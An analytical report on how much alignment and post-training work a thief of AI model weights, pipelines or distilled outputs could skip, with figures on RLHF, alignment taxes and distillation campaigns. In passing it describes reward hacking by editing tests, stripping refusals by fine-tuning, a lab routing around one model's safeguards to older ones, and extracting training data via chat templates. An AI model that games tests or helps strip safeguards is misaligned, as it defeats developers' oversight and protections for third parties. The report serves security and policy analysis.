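# Alignment training as part of an AI model's usefulness: what a thief of model weights can and cannot skip

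## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, including code, one small piece at a time. Its behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training and stores in ordinary files. Anyone who copies those files can run the model without the developer's permission. Making a model behave as people want is usually called "alignment", and it takes up much of the time between the first long training run and the product's release.

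One claim is that most alignment work turns the raw result of training into something usable, so a thief who skips it has a worse product, or hardly a product at all. People who worry about theft often assume instead that skipping alignment saves the thief the months the developer spends on it, so the thief catches up or pulls ahead. Which view is right depends on what "alignment" covers and on which files the thief took.

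### How a developer makes a model

Pretraining comes first and usually takes most of the computation. The developer runs trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) through the network and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to whichever token actually comes next. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the quantity that training maximises as

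$$J_{\text{pre}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(x^t\mid x^{<t})\right]$$

where θ stands for the weights, x for a text from the training collection, and π for the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. Within a text every token has the same weight in the sum, whether it belongs to a careful proof or to a spam comment. The result is a base model. It continues text, and the formula gives it no reason to prefer a good continuation to a bad one that is more likely.

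Everything after that is post-training. It normally begins with instruction tuning, in which people write requests and good responses to them, and the developer trains the model on the responses using the same formula as before. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did this at OpenAI with about 13,000 prompts and about 40 contractors, starting from the base model GPT-3. They called the finished models InstructGPT.

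The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Contractors rank several outputs for the same prompt. A separate network, the reward model, learns from the rankings to predict which output people would prefer. Then the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the target is now

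$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here r is the score of answer y to prompt x. The second term measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, usually the model after instruction tuning, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model that drifts too far produces answers that score well but read badly.

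Reasoning reinforcement learning keeps this loop but scores answers with an automatic check instead of a guess about human taste. In mathematics and programming, a computer can compare the final answer with the known one or run the code against its tests. Wang and colleagues credit DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, with showing that such training can elicit long step-by-step reasoning from a base model that has seen no worked examples of reasoning. The known weakness is reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting the check, for instance by editing the test instead of fixing the program.

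Safety-specific training is the part of post-training meant to prevent harm, mainly by teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. It uses the same methods as the rest of post-training. The developer adds refusals to the instruction examples or has raters mark down harmful answers. Ouyang and colleagues note that their techniques could also train refusals, though they had not yet used them for that. In practice developers mix this training with the other stages, so this report gives it its own place in the sequence partly for convenience. A model that has had the rest of post-training but not the refusal training is called a helpful-only model.

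The last stage is testing and release. The developer measures what the model can do, checks for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, builds filters and monitoring around the model, and decides who gets access. None of this has to change the weights, though the developer may train the model further after a bad test result.

### One failing program, two models

Suppose a user pastes in a function that fails its test and adds "fix this failing program". A base model processes this as the opening of a document and outputs a plausible continuation. That could be a corrected function, a reply from another forum user with the same complaint, or more faulty code.

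*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) reports that when a user's code contained subtle mistakes, Codex, a GPT model further trained on public code, might continue with code that looked fine but was wrong, even though it was capable of better. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) explains that buggy code in the training text is usually followed by more buggy code, so a bug is the better prediction. Larger models wrote more correct code overall, but the gap between their results on clean and buggy prompts was wider.

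*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports a much steeper drop in a later test. Researchers gave four code models the beginning of a function, either clean or with a potential bug. On one set of problems, the potential bug reduced the share of completions that passed the tests at the first attempt from between 41% and 55% to between 0.5% and 3%. The models were small even for their time, and they were asked to finish the function, not to repair it. It is also unclear why they failed. The paper conjectures that the models either missed the small change or detected it but could not work around it. Chen and colleagues would class such an inability as incompetence, and keep "misaligned" for a system that can do the task and doesn't. Only misalignment in this sense should be easy to fix with instruction tuning.

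A base model can have much of an ability but use it unreliably. The clearest case comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who asked the largest GPT-3 what a certain list was for in a short program. It produced four multiple-choice options, A to D, which is a sensible continuation of text that might have come from an exam paper. InstructGPT explained the list's purpose in a paragraph, though the researchers admit the explanation was not entirely correct. They add that GPT-3 did answer the question about half the time.

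A fully post-trained model given the failing program replies to the request because of instruction tuning. RLHF pushes the reply towards what raters liked, perhaps a short correction with a note on the faulty line. After reasoning reinforcement learning, the model works through possible causes, and if it has access to a computer, it can run the test, read the error and try again. The refusals learned in safety-specific training don't help the model fix an ordinary program. If the program is ransomware that fails to encrypt its victim's files, that training makes the model decline.

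A thief with only a base model can easily substitute a prompt for some of this. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed fourteen invented conversations with a polite and competent assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's request. This prompt was enough to make Anthropic's base models behave like assistants. They left completely unprompted models out of their human comparisons because such models would rarely keep to the dialogue format or stop where a reply should stop.

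### Two meanings of "alignment"

Applied to the ransomware request, "aligned" can mean two things. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns the AI's motive, so more knowledge would make the AI a better assistant but not more aligned. The definition also doesn't require the operator to be the developer or a decent person, so a model that repairs the ransomware for a thief is aligned with the thief.

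The other meaning is that the model should not help its operator hurt other people. Askell and colleagues combined both meanings in the phrase "helpful, honest, and harmless", but conceded that helpfulness to the user and harmlessness to others will conflict when somebody wants help with a harmful activity. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a commentary on the company's public description of how its models should behave, separates them, with empowering developers and users as one goal and preventing serious harm as another.

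Training made InstructGPT better at doing what its operator wanted, even when that was harmful. It followed most instructions even when the result could cause real-world damage, and when Ouyang and colleagues instructed it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of equal size.

The claim that a thief needs to keep a model's alignment is much stronger for alignment with the operator than for refusals. A thief wants a model that follows instructions just as much as the developer's customers do. The thief also needs most of the model's honesty, since someone who asks whether a program now works has every reason to want a true answer. But someone running the model privately may have no use for refusals, and removing them improves the product if they block what that person wants to do.

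Some definitions blur this distinction. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) reasonably treats alignment as important both commercially and for safety, but measures it against the developer's intentions. A stolen model could score perfectly on that measure and still serve the thief badly, because its weights still encode those intentions. Some training also fits both categories. A habit of asking before deleting files protects the operator as well as third parties, and we can't determine from a definition alone whether a thief could do without it.

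### A weak claim, a strong claim and the case for delay

The weak form of the claim is that some alignment work makes a model more useful to whoever runs it. One solid example is enough to establish this, and InstructGPT is probably one. Human raters preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

In its strong form, the claim is that a thief can drop no part of alignment without loss. A single separable step, meaning one the thief can leave out or undo while losing little usefulness, would refute it. Refusals are the obvious candidate. A writer can easily prove the weak form and then argue as if the strong one had been proved. Neither form specifies how much time the thief could save. If the indispensable part of alignment took two weeks and the rest took eight months, the weak form would be true and the thief would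 still save eight months.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Aligning adds time* (2017) gives the fullest statement of the opposing view, that alignment is mostly delay. Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One is in a hurry but careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of producing an aligned advanced AI, while the other cuts every corner. He proposes that the careful project will normally need at least 50% more time, or two more years, whichever is less. It needs the extra time for additional components, properties that must hold everywhere in the system, deeper testing and slower approval of changes. Sometimes it also has to give up a quick solution that isn't safe. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn* time, concludes that a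 careful group needs more than a year's lead over its rivals, and enough secrecy not to lose that lead at once. On this view, theft is so dangerous because the thief gets the careful group's progress and is free to ignore its caution.

Yudkowsky argues mainly by analogy with space probes, hospital equipment and NASA software that costs a hundred times the usual amount per line. Yudkowsky observes that most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. This analogy can also support the opposing view, because even the buyer of the cheapest rocket on the market wants it not to explode.

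Applying the argument to theft raises a larger difficulty. The corner-cutting project in the comparison ends with an unaligned superintelligence, which a thief could not put to work. Yudkowsky also distinguishes "real value alignment" from training a system by reinforcement to obey orders, and counts the former as the additional work. On that reading, the corner-cutting project can do its own instruction tuning and RLHF, so the delay view is compatible with the weak form of the claim. It conflicts with the strong form over the remaining work, which consists of tools for inspecting the model, monitoring, long test phases, and sign-off. The amount of remaining work for a present-day language model has to be measured, and the 2017 page contains no such measurements.

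A thief who takes the finished weights has no alignment training left to skip, because the weights already include the developer's post-training. Both sides tend to picture a thief who still has that work to do. The claim matters most when the thief has only a base model or plans to train a successor.

### The alignment tax

The standard term for the cost of alignment is "alignment tax". Wiktionary traces it to an August 2019 talk by Christiano, crediting the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". A comment under his post about the talk, *AI alignment landscape*, points out that the tax applies to alignment and not to competence. Its size therefore depends on how instruction tuning is classified. Counting it as alignment raises the total cost of alignment, but the benefits of tuning offset much of that cost. If instruction tuning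 counts as competence instead, what remains under "alignment" looks much more like pure cost.

Early definitions assumed that the alignment tax could not fall below zero. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry describes a scale from "no tax", the best case, to a "max tax" at which an aligned system is useless. Askell and colleagues had already found that an alignment intervention could improve performance, and they headed their results "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". When the assistant conversations were placed before the request, their smaller models got worse at writing Python functions, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, got noticeably better. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) later discussed this possibility under what is now its usual name, "negative alignment tax". The experiment tested only a prompt, not training, and Askell and colleagues warn that heavier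 interventions may still carry a tax.

Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Work such as *Code Red!* (2025), a study of harmful requests in programming, still uses this division. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is what the developer spends on researchers' time, computation and human feedback for alignment. Leike's very rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned well enough to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3 and about three once OpenAI could reuse its data and code.

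Which of these taxes apply to a thief depends on what was stolen. Someone who steals finished weights inherits any performance tax but avoids the other two, because the developer has already spent the money and time. Someone who steals a base model starts without the performance tax and has to decide how much of the spending and waiting to repeat.

For the performance tax Leike proposes a unit that allows comparison across tasks. Let the unaligned model reach performance Z on some task and the aligned model a lower performance Z′. Give the aligned model more computation at the time of use, for example by generating several answers and keeping the best, until it is back at Z. If that takes T% more computation, the tax is T%. A model that always needs the best of two answers does twice the work, so its tax is 100%. In general, needing the best of N answers on a fraction f of tasks costs f ×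 (N − 1) in extra computation. (Leike's own second example, the best of four on a tenth of tasks, comes out at 40% because it counts all four answers. The extra ones come to 30%.)

The same unit can express a negative tax. GPT-3 answered the question about the list roughly half the time. If each attempt is independent and the user can recognise an answer on sight, four attempts give about a 94% chance of at least one answer. A thief running the base model would then need 300% more computation to usually get what a post-trained model supplies on the first attempt. Leike thinks the real gap is wider, and that most of OpenAI's customers would prefer InstructGPT even to a base model given a lot of extra computation.

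The measure requires a way to pick the best answer. Tests are enough for a failing program, but for an open research question somebody has to read all the answers, and T does not include that labour. The measure also fails when no number of attempts gets the weaker model to Z.

How much a given tax matters depends on what the model is for. In a competitive market, Leike argues, even a 10% tax might be too much, because customers can switch. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses, and rivals with fewer restrictions were more widely adopted, though Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways. For AI systems that do alignment research inside a laboratory, Leike thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable, but delays would still be harmful. A state that steals a model to speed up its own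 research is probably in a position more like the laboratory's than a commercial developer's, because it can tolerate running the model inefficiently but wants to save time.

### The order of the assessment

The first step in judging a particular theft is to list what the thief has and lacks, because a base model and a finished one raise different questions. The next step is to measure what instruction tuning and human feedback add to a base model, and then what reasoning reinforcement learning adds. Those measurements come mostly from short tasks with known answers. If the thief wants an automated researcher, an AI system that can do much of the work of AI research itself, the assessment also has to cover whether the model is reliable on long work that is hard to grade. The step after that is to test whether safety-specific training can be removed without damaging the rest of the model,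 and to identify which tests, filters and release steps a thief can omit. The time saved is estimated last, because it includes only the steps that proved separable and that the thief would otherwise have had to perform.

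## The first step: list what was stolen and what is missing

The phrase "stolen model" covers at least five kinds of theft. A thief may take the weights of a finished assistant, a helpful-only version, or a base checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved before post-training. A thief with access to the right systems may take the training pipeline, meaning the data, reward models, practice tasks and code used for post-training. A company can also send a model millions of questions without breaking in and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. What the thief still has to do depends on how much of the developer's alignment work the thief obtained.

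### Finished weights

A thief who copies the weights of a finished assistant gets all of its post-training, so there is none left to repeat or skip. To use the model, the thief needs enough suitable chips and software that feeds text to the network in the right format.

On the day of the theft, the thief and the developer have the same model. The thief can still gain time by using it while the developer is testing it and deciding on its release, but that time comes from skipping precautions after training, not from skipping any of the training itself.

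This thief may not want the model's refusals, and removing them takes extra work. Stealing a helpful-only version, which lacks them, avoids that work. Developers have a reason to keep such a version, because refusals get in the way of testers who want to know the worst a model can do. Dave Banerjee points out in the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* that attackers could also fine-tune the safety measures out of ordinary weights. Stealing the helpful-only version therefore saves at most the work of that fine-tuning.

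### A base checkpoint

Developers save copies of the weights throughout training, so a thief who gets in after pretraining but before release may find nothing more fully trained than a base checkpoint. In that case, there is a strong argument that alignment is part of the product, because the thief has to do instruction tuning, some form of preference training and reinforcement learning for reasoning, or accept a worse model for each one skipped. Refusal training is the only part the thief can skip without obviously making the model less useful.

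The label "base" is less precise than it used to be, though. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that developers increasingly use data once reserved for post-training, such as mathematics and worked reasoning, in earlier stages. A checkpoint from before official post-training may therefore already have some of the finished model's abilities. Whoever assesses the theft should find out what the checkpoint can do rather than rely on its label.

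The thief also doesn't have to invent a post-training recipe. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI published the whole training mixture of its OLMo 2 models. The post-training data consists of 939,000 examples for instruction tuning, 378,000 for preference training and 29,900 for reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Training a stolen base model on this data would probably produce a working assistant, but it is much less clear that it would bring a frontier base model close to what its own developer would have made of it. Barbero and colleagues note that developers usually regard such data as a significant competitive asset, which suggests that the public version doesn't work as well.

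### What the weights reveal about the next model

Any stolen model eventually falls behind newer ones, so a thief who wants to stay near the frontier has to train a successor. Even a thief who stole finished weights then has to do the alignment work that the theft had let them skip.

Banerjee argues that weights are little help with this, because they show the architecture (how the network's layers are built and connected) and not much else about how the developer made the model. Banerjee allows that the weights could also contain trade secrets if the developer trained the model on internal company documents or let it keep learning while staff used it ("online learning"). Attackers could then extract those secrets by prompting. Banerjee also suspects that an attacker good enough to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the algorithmic secrets as well.

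If that last exception holds, theft of the weights alone is rare, and a thief usually gets some part of the pipeline as well. Banerjee gives no evidence of how often thieves get both, and describes the post as hastily written. A reader who commented on it doubted that current models could reveal how their developers trained them, but thought the weights might reveal some of the training data.

Decent evidence now supports the reader's second point. During post-training, developers introduce a chat template, a set of special markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Barbero and colleagues gave models only the markers that open a user's turn and let the models continue. The models produced a request and then an answer, and many of these closely matched examples from the training data. One model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question with the same working and correct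 answer, and only the wrong options differed. The researchers could check for matches because the models' training data was public.

They then tested whether the extracted material was good enough to train on. They collected about 930,000 samples, filtered them with Google's Gemini 2.5, and used them to instruction-tune the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model. The resulting model scored 78% on grade-school mathematics, against 74% for a model tuned on the original data. It scored 17% against 21% on harder mathematics, about the same on several tests of knowledge and reading, and only 50% against 66% on instruction following. A similar experiment with reinforcement learning used 57,000 problems extracted from a model already trained that way. A fresh base model trained on these problems reached comparable scores on four mathematics benchmarks.

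The method requires control over the chat template, which customers of a closed model normally lack but anyone running stolen weights has. So finished weights also contain a rough, partial copy of the post-training data, and Banerjee's "not much else" is somewhat too strong. How much this would help with a frontier model is uncertain. The experiments used small models, a stronger model cleaned the data, and a sample of text doesn't include the software environments used to train newer models. The weakest score was on instruction following, which is the first thing a thief needs from post-training.

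A stolen model might also help attackers build a successor by doing research itself, a possibility Banerjee takes more seriously. Suppose OpenAI were using an unreleased GPT-8 that made its AI research five times faster. Banerjee argues that attackers who stole it could run it privately and speed up their own research by the same factor, which would make it much easier for a lagging country to leap ahead. An unreleased model without that effect may be worth much less.

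The argument seems right in outline, but the factor of five probably wouldn't carry over. A research speed-up depends on how many copies of the model a laboratory can run and how many of the resulting ideas it can test, and both take chips. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, makes the related point that frontier companies can run more of the best AIs on their own research than rivals can. The speed-up also depends on how finished the stolen model is. Banerjee's category includes models already in use inside the company and models still under development. A model that staff rely on for research has had its post-training, but one taken halfway through development may be a base checkpoint, which the thief would have to finish before it could speed up any research.

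### The training pipeline

A thief who takes the training pipeline gets the tools for aligning a model, but not an aligned model. The pipeline might include human preference data, the reward models trained on it, practice environments (simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic checks), and the code that connects them. The thief still needs a base model, many chips, and time to run the training. Some parts of the pipeline may also not suit the thief's base model. A reward model trained on one model's answers may score another's less reliably, and an environment may be too hard for a weaker base model to learn anything from.

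The thief can leave out the safety-specific parts, such as refusal examples and graders that mark down harmful answers. This is easy if the developer kept them in separate files, but if they are scattered through general data, the thief has to find them first.

Much of the pipeline's value lies in the decisions it records. For every setting in the final code, the developer may have tried and rejected several others. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written by Denain and Wu (2026) for Epoch AI, estimates how much of the money goes to such work by comparing what three companies spent on R&D compute with the cost of the final training runs behind their released models.

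| Company | Period of spending | R&D computation | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. Part of it went to final runs, meaning the pretraining and post-training of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released.

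If these figures are taken at face value, repeating only the final runs would take about a tenth of OpenAI's research computation, an eighth of Z.ai's and a bit less than a quarter of MiniMax's. A thief who somehow knew everything the developer learned from the rest could skip it. A thief with only the weights has the product of the final runs but few of those lessons, and must repeat many of the developer's experiments before training a successor.

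I would not read the figures as more exact than that. They measure spending, and Denain and Wu warn that chips probably sit idle more during experiments, so final runs may account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generator whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Some of the research was presumably for later models, so a thief of the current one would not have had to repeat it. Most importantly, the figures don't separate alignment experiments from pretraining experiments, so they can't show that alignment accounts for most of a model's cost. They are also getting old. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

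If companies could easily learn these lessons from rivals, the ones further behind should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu call the evidence from three companies inconclusive. The evidence does suggest that watching the leaders from outside has not removed the need to experiment. A stolen pipeline might reduce that need further, since it contains the settings that worked, but it would still leave out most of what failed unless the thief also took the experiment records.

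### Copied outputs

Developers legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling the company's Claude models without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges and concentrated on programming and software tool use. Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, had over 3.4 million and also sought data analysis, computer use and image interpretation. DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller, at just over 150,000 exchanges, but more varied. DeepSeek collected step-by-step reasoning and had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, using it as the reward model for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning.

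The scale has since grown. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Alibaba also used Claude to help develop reinforcement learning environments, while Zhipu (the Chinese name of Z.ai) used it to judge outputs, filter training data and write tasks with tests. These are parts of a training pipeline, so copying a model's outputs can also mean acquiring part of a pipeline.

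These accusations come from a company that sells the model and campaigns for export controls on chips. None of the three laboratories named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The NSA, CISA and FBI have since backed the general charge. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. Some of its details are hard to accept, however. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had copied by the middle of 2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August of that year.

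Someone who trains a model on another model's answers gets part of the benefit of its alignment training indirectly. The answers show how a well-trained assistant responds, so a model that learns to imitate them picks up part of the instruction tuning and part of the reasoning style. It may not pick up the refusals. Anthropic reports that Claude's safeguards against misuse do not transfer to a distilled model, so whoever distills it does not have to remove them.

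The copier must still supply a base model and do a lot of training. When researchers trained Qwen models on DeepSeek-R1's answers, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1, but the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 28.9%. Epoch AI, which reports these results, thinks distillation can reduce the computation needed by several times but probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage. Copiers will probably also have to build practice environments and run reinforcement learning themselves, because a model that has to reason in many settings typically needs to learn from its own mistakes as well as from another model's successful answers.

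### Do copiers value post-training most?

These campaigns could be read as evidence of what competitors value in a model. Large companies could have asked Claude about anything, but they concentrated on reasoning, programming and tool use, which developers work on in post-training. Their willingness to open thousands of fake accounts for this material suggests that a thief would also see post-training as valuable, rather than as a burden to avoid.

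The most detailed public analysis is *Adversarial Distillation*, a June 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It describes four ways a company can use another model's outputs: to generate new training data, extract written-out reasoning, clean its existing data, or grade its own model's answers during reinforcement learning. Only the grading belongs entirely to post-training. The other three can also feed pretraining, so an exchange with Claude is not necessarily an attempt to copy post-training.

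The volume of text supports the same conclusion. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the 16 million exchanges contain 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the roughly 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek used for the supervised fine-tuning of R1. A third of the total would be about 8 to 21 times as much, not orders of magnitude more, as CNAS says. Dividing the total equally is also misleading, because DeepSeek had only about 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, it collected less text than R1's fine-tuning used. MiniMax probably had many times what one round of fine-tuning requires, and may well have used some of it earlier in training.

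The market test has a more basic problem. Companies that can only buy answers never had the choice between Claude's post-training and its base weights, so their behaviour isn't evidence of which they would prefer. A good answer to a programming question also draws on what the model learned in pretraining. Buyers also look for what they lack. Text for pretraining is widely available online, while CNAS describes the Chinese industry for expert-written data and practice environments as relatively underdeveloped. A laboratory in that position would seek post-training material even if pretraining contributed more to the finished model.

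The campaigns show that laboratories with their own base models will go to great trouble to get more and better post-training material. That is good evidence for the weak form of the claim, but it doesn't show that copiers value post-training most. Nobody outside these companies knows how much they gained. CNAS explains that to measure the gain, analysts would have to train the same model twice, with and without the copied data, and they have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars it would cost.

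The campaigns also bear on the strong form, because the copiers treated refusals differently from the models' other behavior. Zhipu wanted to copy computer security skills and first tried Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. According to Anthropic, the attempt failed because of Fable's safeguards, and Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, which Anthropic thinks were for training DeepSeek's models to steer away from banned topics. A thief who removes the developer's restrictions may therefore have others to add, and that training also takes time.

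The table assumes a thief who wants a useful model and does not care about keeping the developer's refusals. A thief who has several of these assets only needs to do the work that none of them covers.

| What the thief has | Alignment work already inside | What the thief must still do | What the thief could drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished assistant weights | All of the developer's post-training | Run the model; repeat post-training only for a successor | Refusals, by removing them |
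| Base checkpoint | Little, apart from instruction and reasoning data mixed into earlier training | Instruction tuning, preference training, reasoning reinforcement learning | Refusal training, by never doing it |
| Helpful-only version | All post-training except refusals | Run the model; repeat post-training only for a successor | Nothing further in the weights |
| Training pipeline | The data, graders, tasks and code, but no trained assistant | Find a base model and chips, adapt the parts, run the training | Safety data and graders, if they are easy to separate |
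| Copied outputs | Part of the assistant's behaviour, as examples | Find a base model, train on the answers, run further reinforcement learning | The developer's refusals, which do not transfer |

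## Measuring what instruction tuning and human feedback add

A thief who took a base checkpoint has to decide whether to redo the developer's instruction tuning and RLHF. To estimate what the thief would lose by skipping them, an evaluator can compare a base model with its post-trained version on the same tasks. The result depends a lot on the measure. Human raters see a large improvement from post-training, exam scores barely change, and the model's probabilities can become less reliable.

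The comparison works best when the developer has saved a copy of the model after each stage, but outsiders rarely get those copies. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting, notes that Meta releases no checkpoints between its base models and the finished ones, so comparing the two measures the combined effect of instruction tuning, RLHF, safety filtering and formatting. Base models also don't reliably follow a chat template or fill in a structured form, so testing both models in a chat format partly measures whether the base model knows the format. For this comparison, the researchers therefore had the models continue a series of numbers.

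### What RLHF trains a model to do

The simplified RLHF target given earlier has two parts, a reward and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues trained the final InstructGPT models on a version with a third part:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

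The first term is again the reward model's score. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often people would prefer the higher-scoring one. The predicted rate is 73% for a one-point gap and 88% for a two-point gap. The reward model had only 6 billion parameters, even when it scored the 175-billion-parameter model's answers.

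The second term is the drift penalty for a single answer, where SFT (supervised fine-tuning) marks the copy of the model saved after instruction tuning. If training has raised an answer's probability from 1% to 10%, the logarithm is 2.3 and the model loses 2.3β points for giving that answer.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic report a test that shows why drift needs a limit. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against only one of them. The two reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the language model had started to exploit that reward model's errors.

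The third term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text well, and γ sets how much this counts. Ouyang and colleagues added it because RLHF without it made the model worse at some tasks GPT-3 could already do.

### Human preference

Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. That comparison is a little unfair because GPT-3 had no help with the format, so two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a prompt with examples that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. Raters still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given the better of these prompts.

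On the reward model's scale, an 85% preference is a gap of about 1.7 points and a 71% preference is a gap of about 0.9. If the scale holds across both comparisons, a good prompt, which took two people an hour to produce, closed roughly half of the gap between the base model and the finished one. Instruction tuning alone did better than the prompt, and RLHF improved on instruction tuning.

Some of the improvement clearly went beyond style. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, 41% of GPT-3's answers included made-up information, compared with 21% of InstructGPT's. InstructGPT also followed explicit limits such as "answer in two paragraphs" more often.

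Preference ratings have several weaknesses as a measure of usefulness. The raters had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted, and they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. About 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, so the 85% figure mostly describes that kind of work. Raters can also teach a model habits that make it less useful. When somebody asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. The researchers suspect they caused this by telling raters to reward humility.

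The choice of training data mattered. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. Raters preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively, and the two models were only about as good as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt. InstructGPT's instruction tuning used only 13,000 prompts, but they resembled what customers asked for. A thief who tunes on a large amount of the wrong material may gain very little over prompting.

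### Benchmarks, with and without examples in the prompt

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and it can be run zero-shot or few-shot. In a zero-shot test, the model gets only the task. In a few-shot test, the prompt first shows some solved examples, so a base model can pick up the format and the kind of answer expected. An evaluator should run both, because a post-trained model that beats its base model only in the zero-shot test has probably become easier to use rather than more capable.

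Bai and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern when they averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion for a range of model sizes. Small models lost a lot of accuracy after RLHF. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than their base versions zero-shot and about the same few-shot, so for them RLHF added roughly what a few examples in the prompt would have. The small models may have lost accuracy partly because the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models and may have suited those models best.

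RLHF can help with skills it doesn't directly teach. When Bai and colleagues applied it to models already tuned on code, the models scored higher on a Python benchmark, although the RLHF data contained no programming. The researchers presume the models had become better at following instructions in general.

OpenAI made the same kind of comparison for GPT-4 in 2023, using the multiple-choice parts of academic and professional exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0%. The prompts included solved questions in a similar format, which made this a few-shot test, so the result fits Anthropic's. OpenAI did report that the model became more factually accurate and kept more closely to the behaviour the company wanted.

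RLHF can also make a model worse at some tasks. Without the pretraining term, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP (both reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and translation from French to English. Mixing in pretraining text improved all of these scores and put the model ahead of GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it remained behind on the others. Raising β instead, to keep the model closer to its starting point, never fully recovered the reading scores and lowered the reward considerably. In this case, a thief could have avoided most of the lost performance by copying a published formula.

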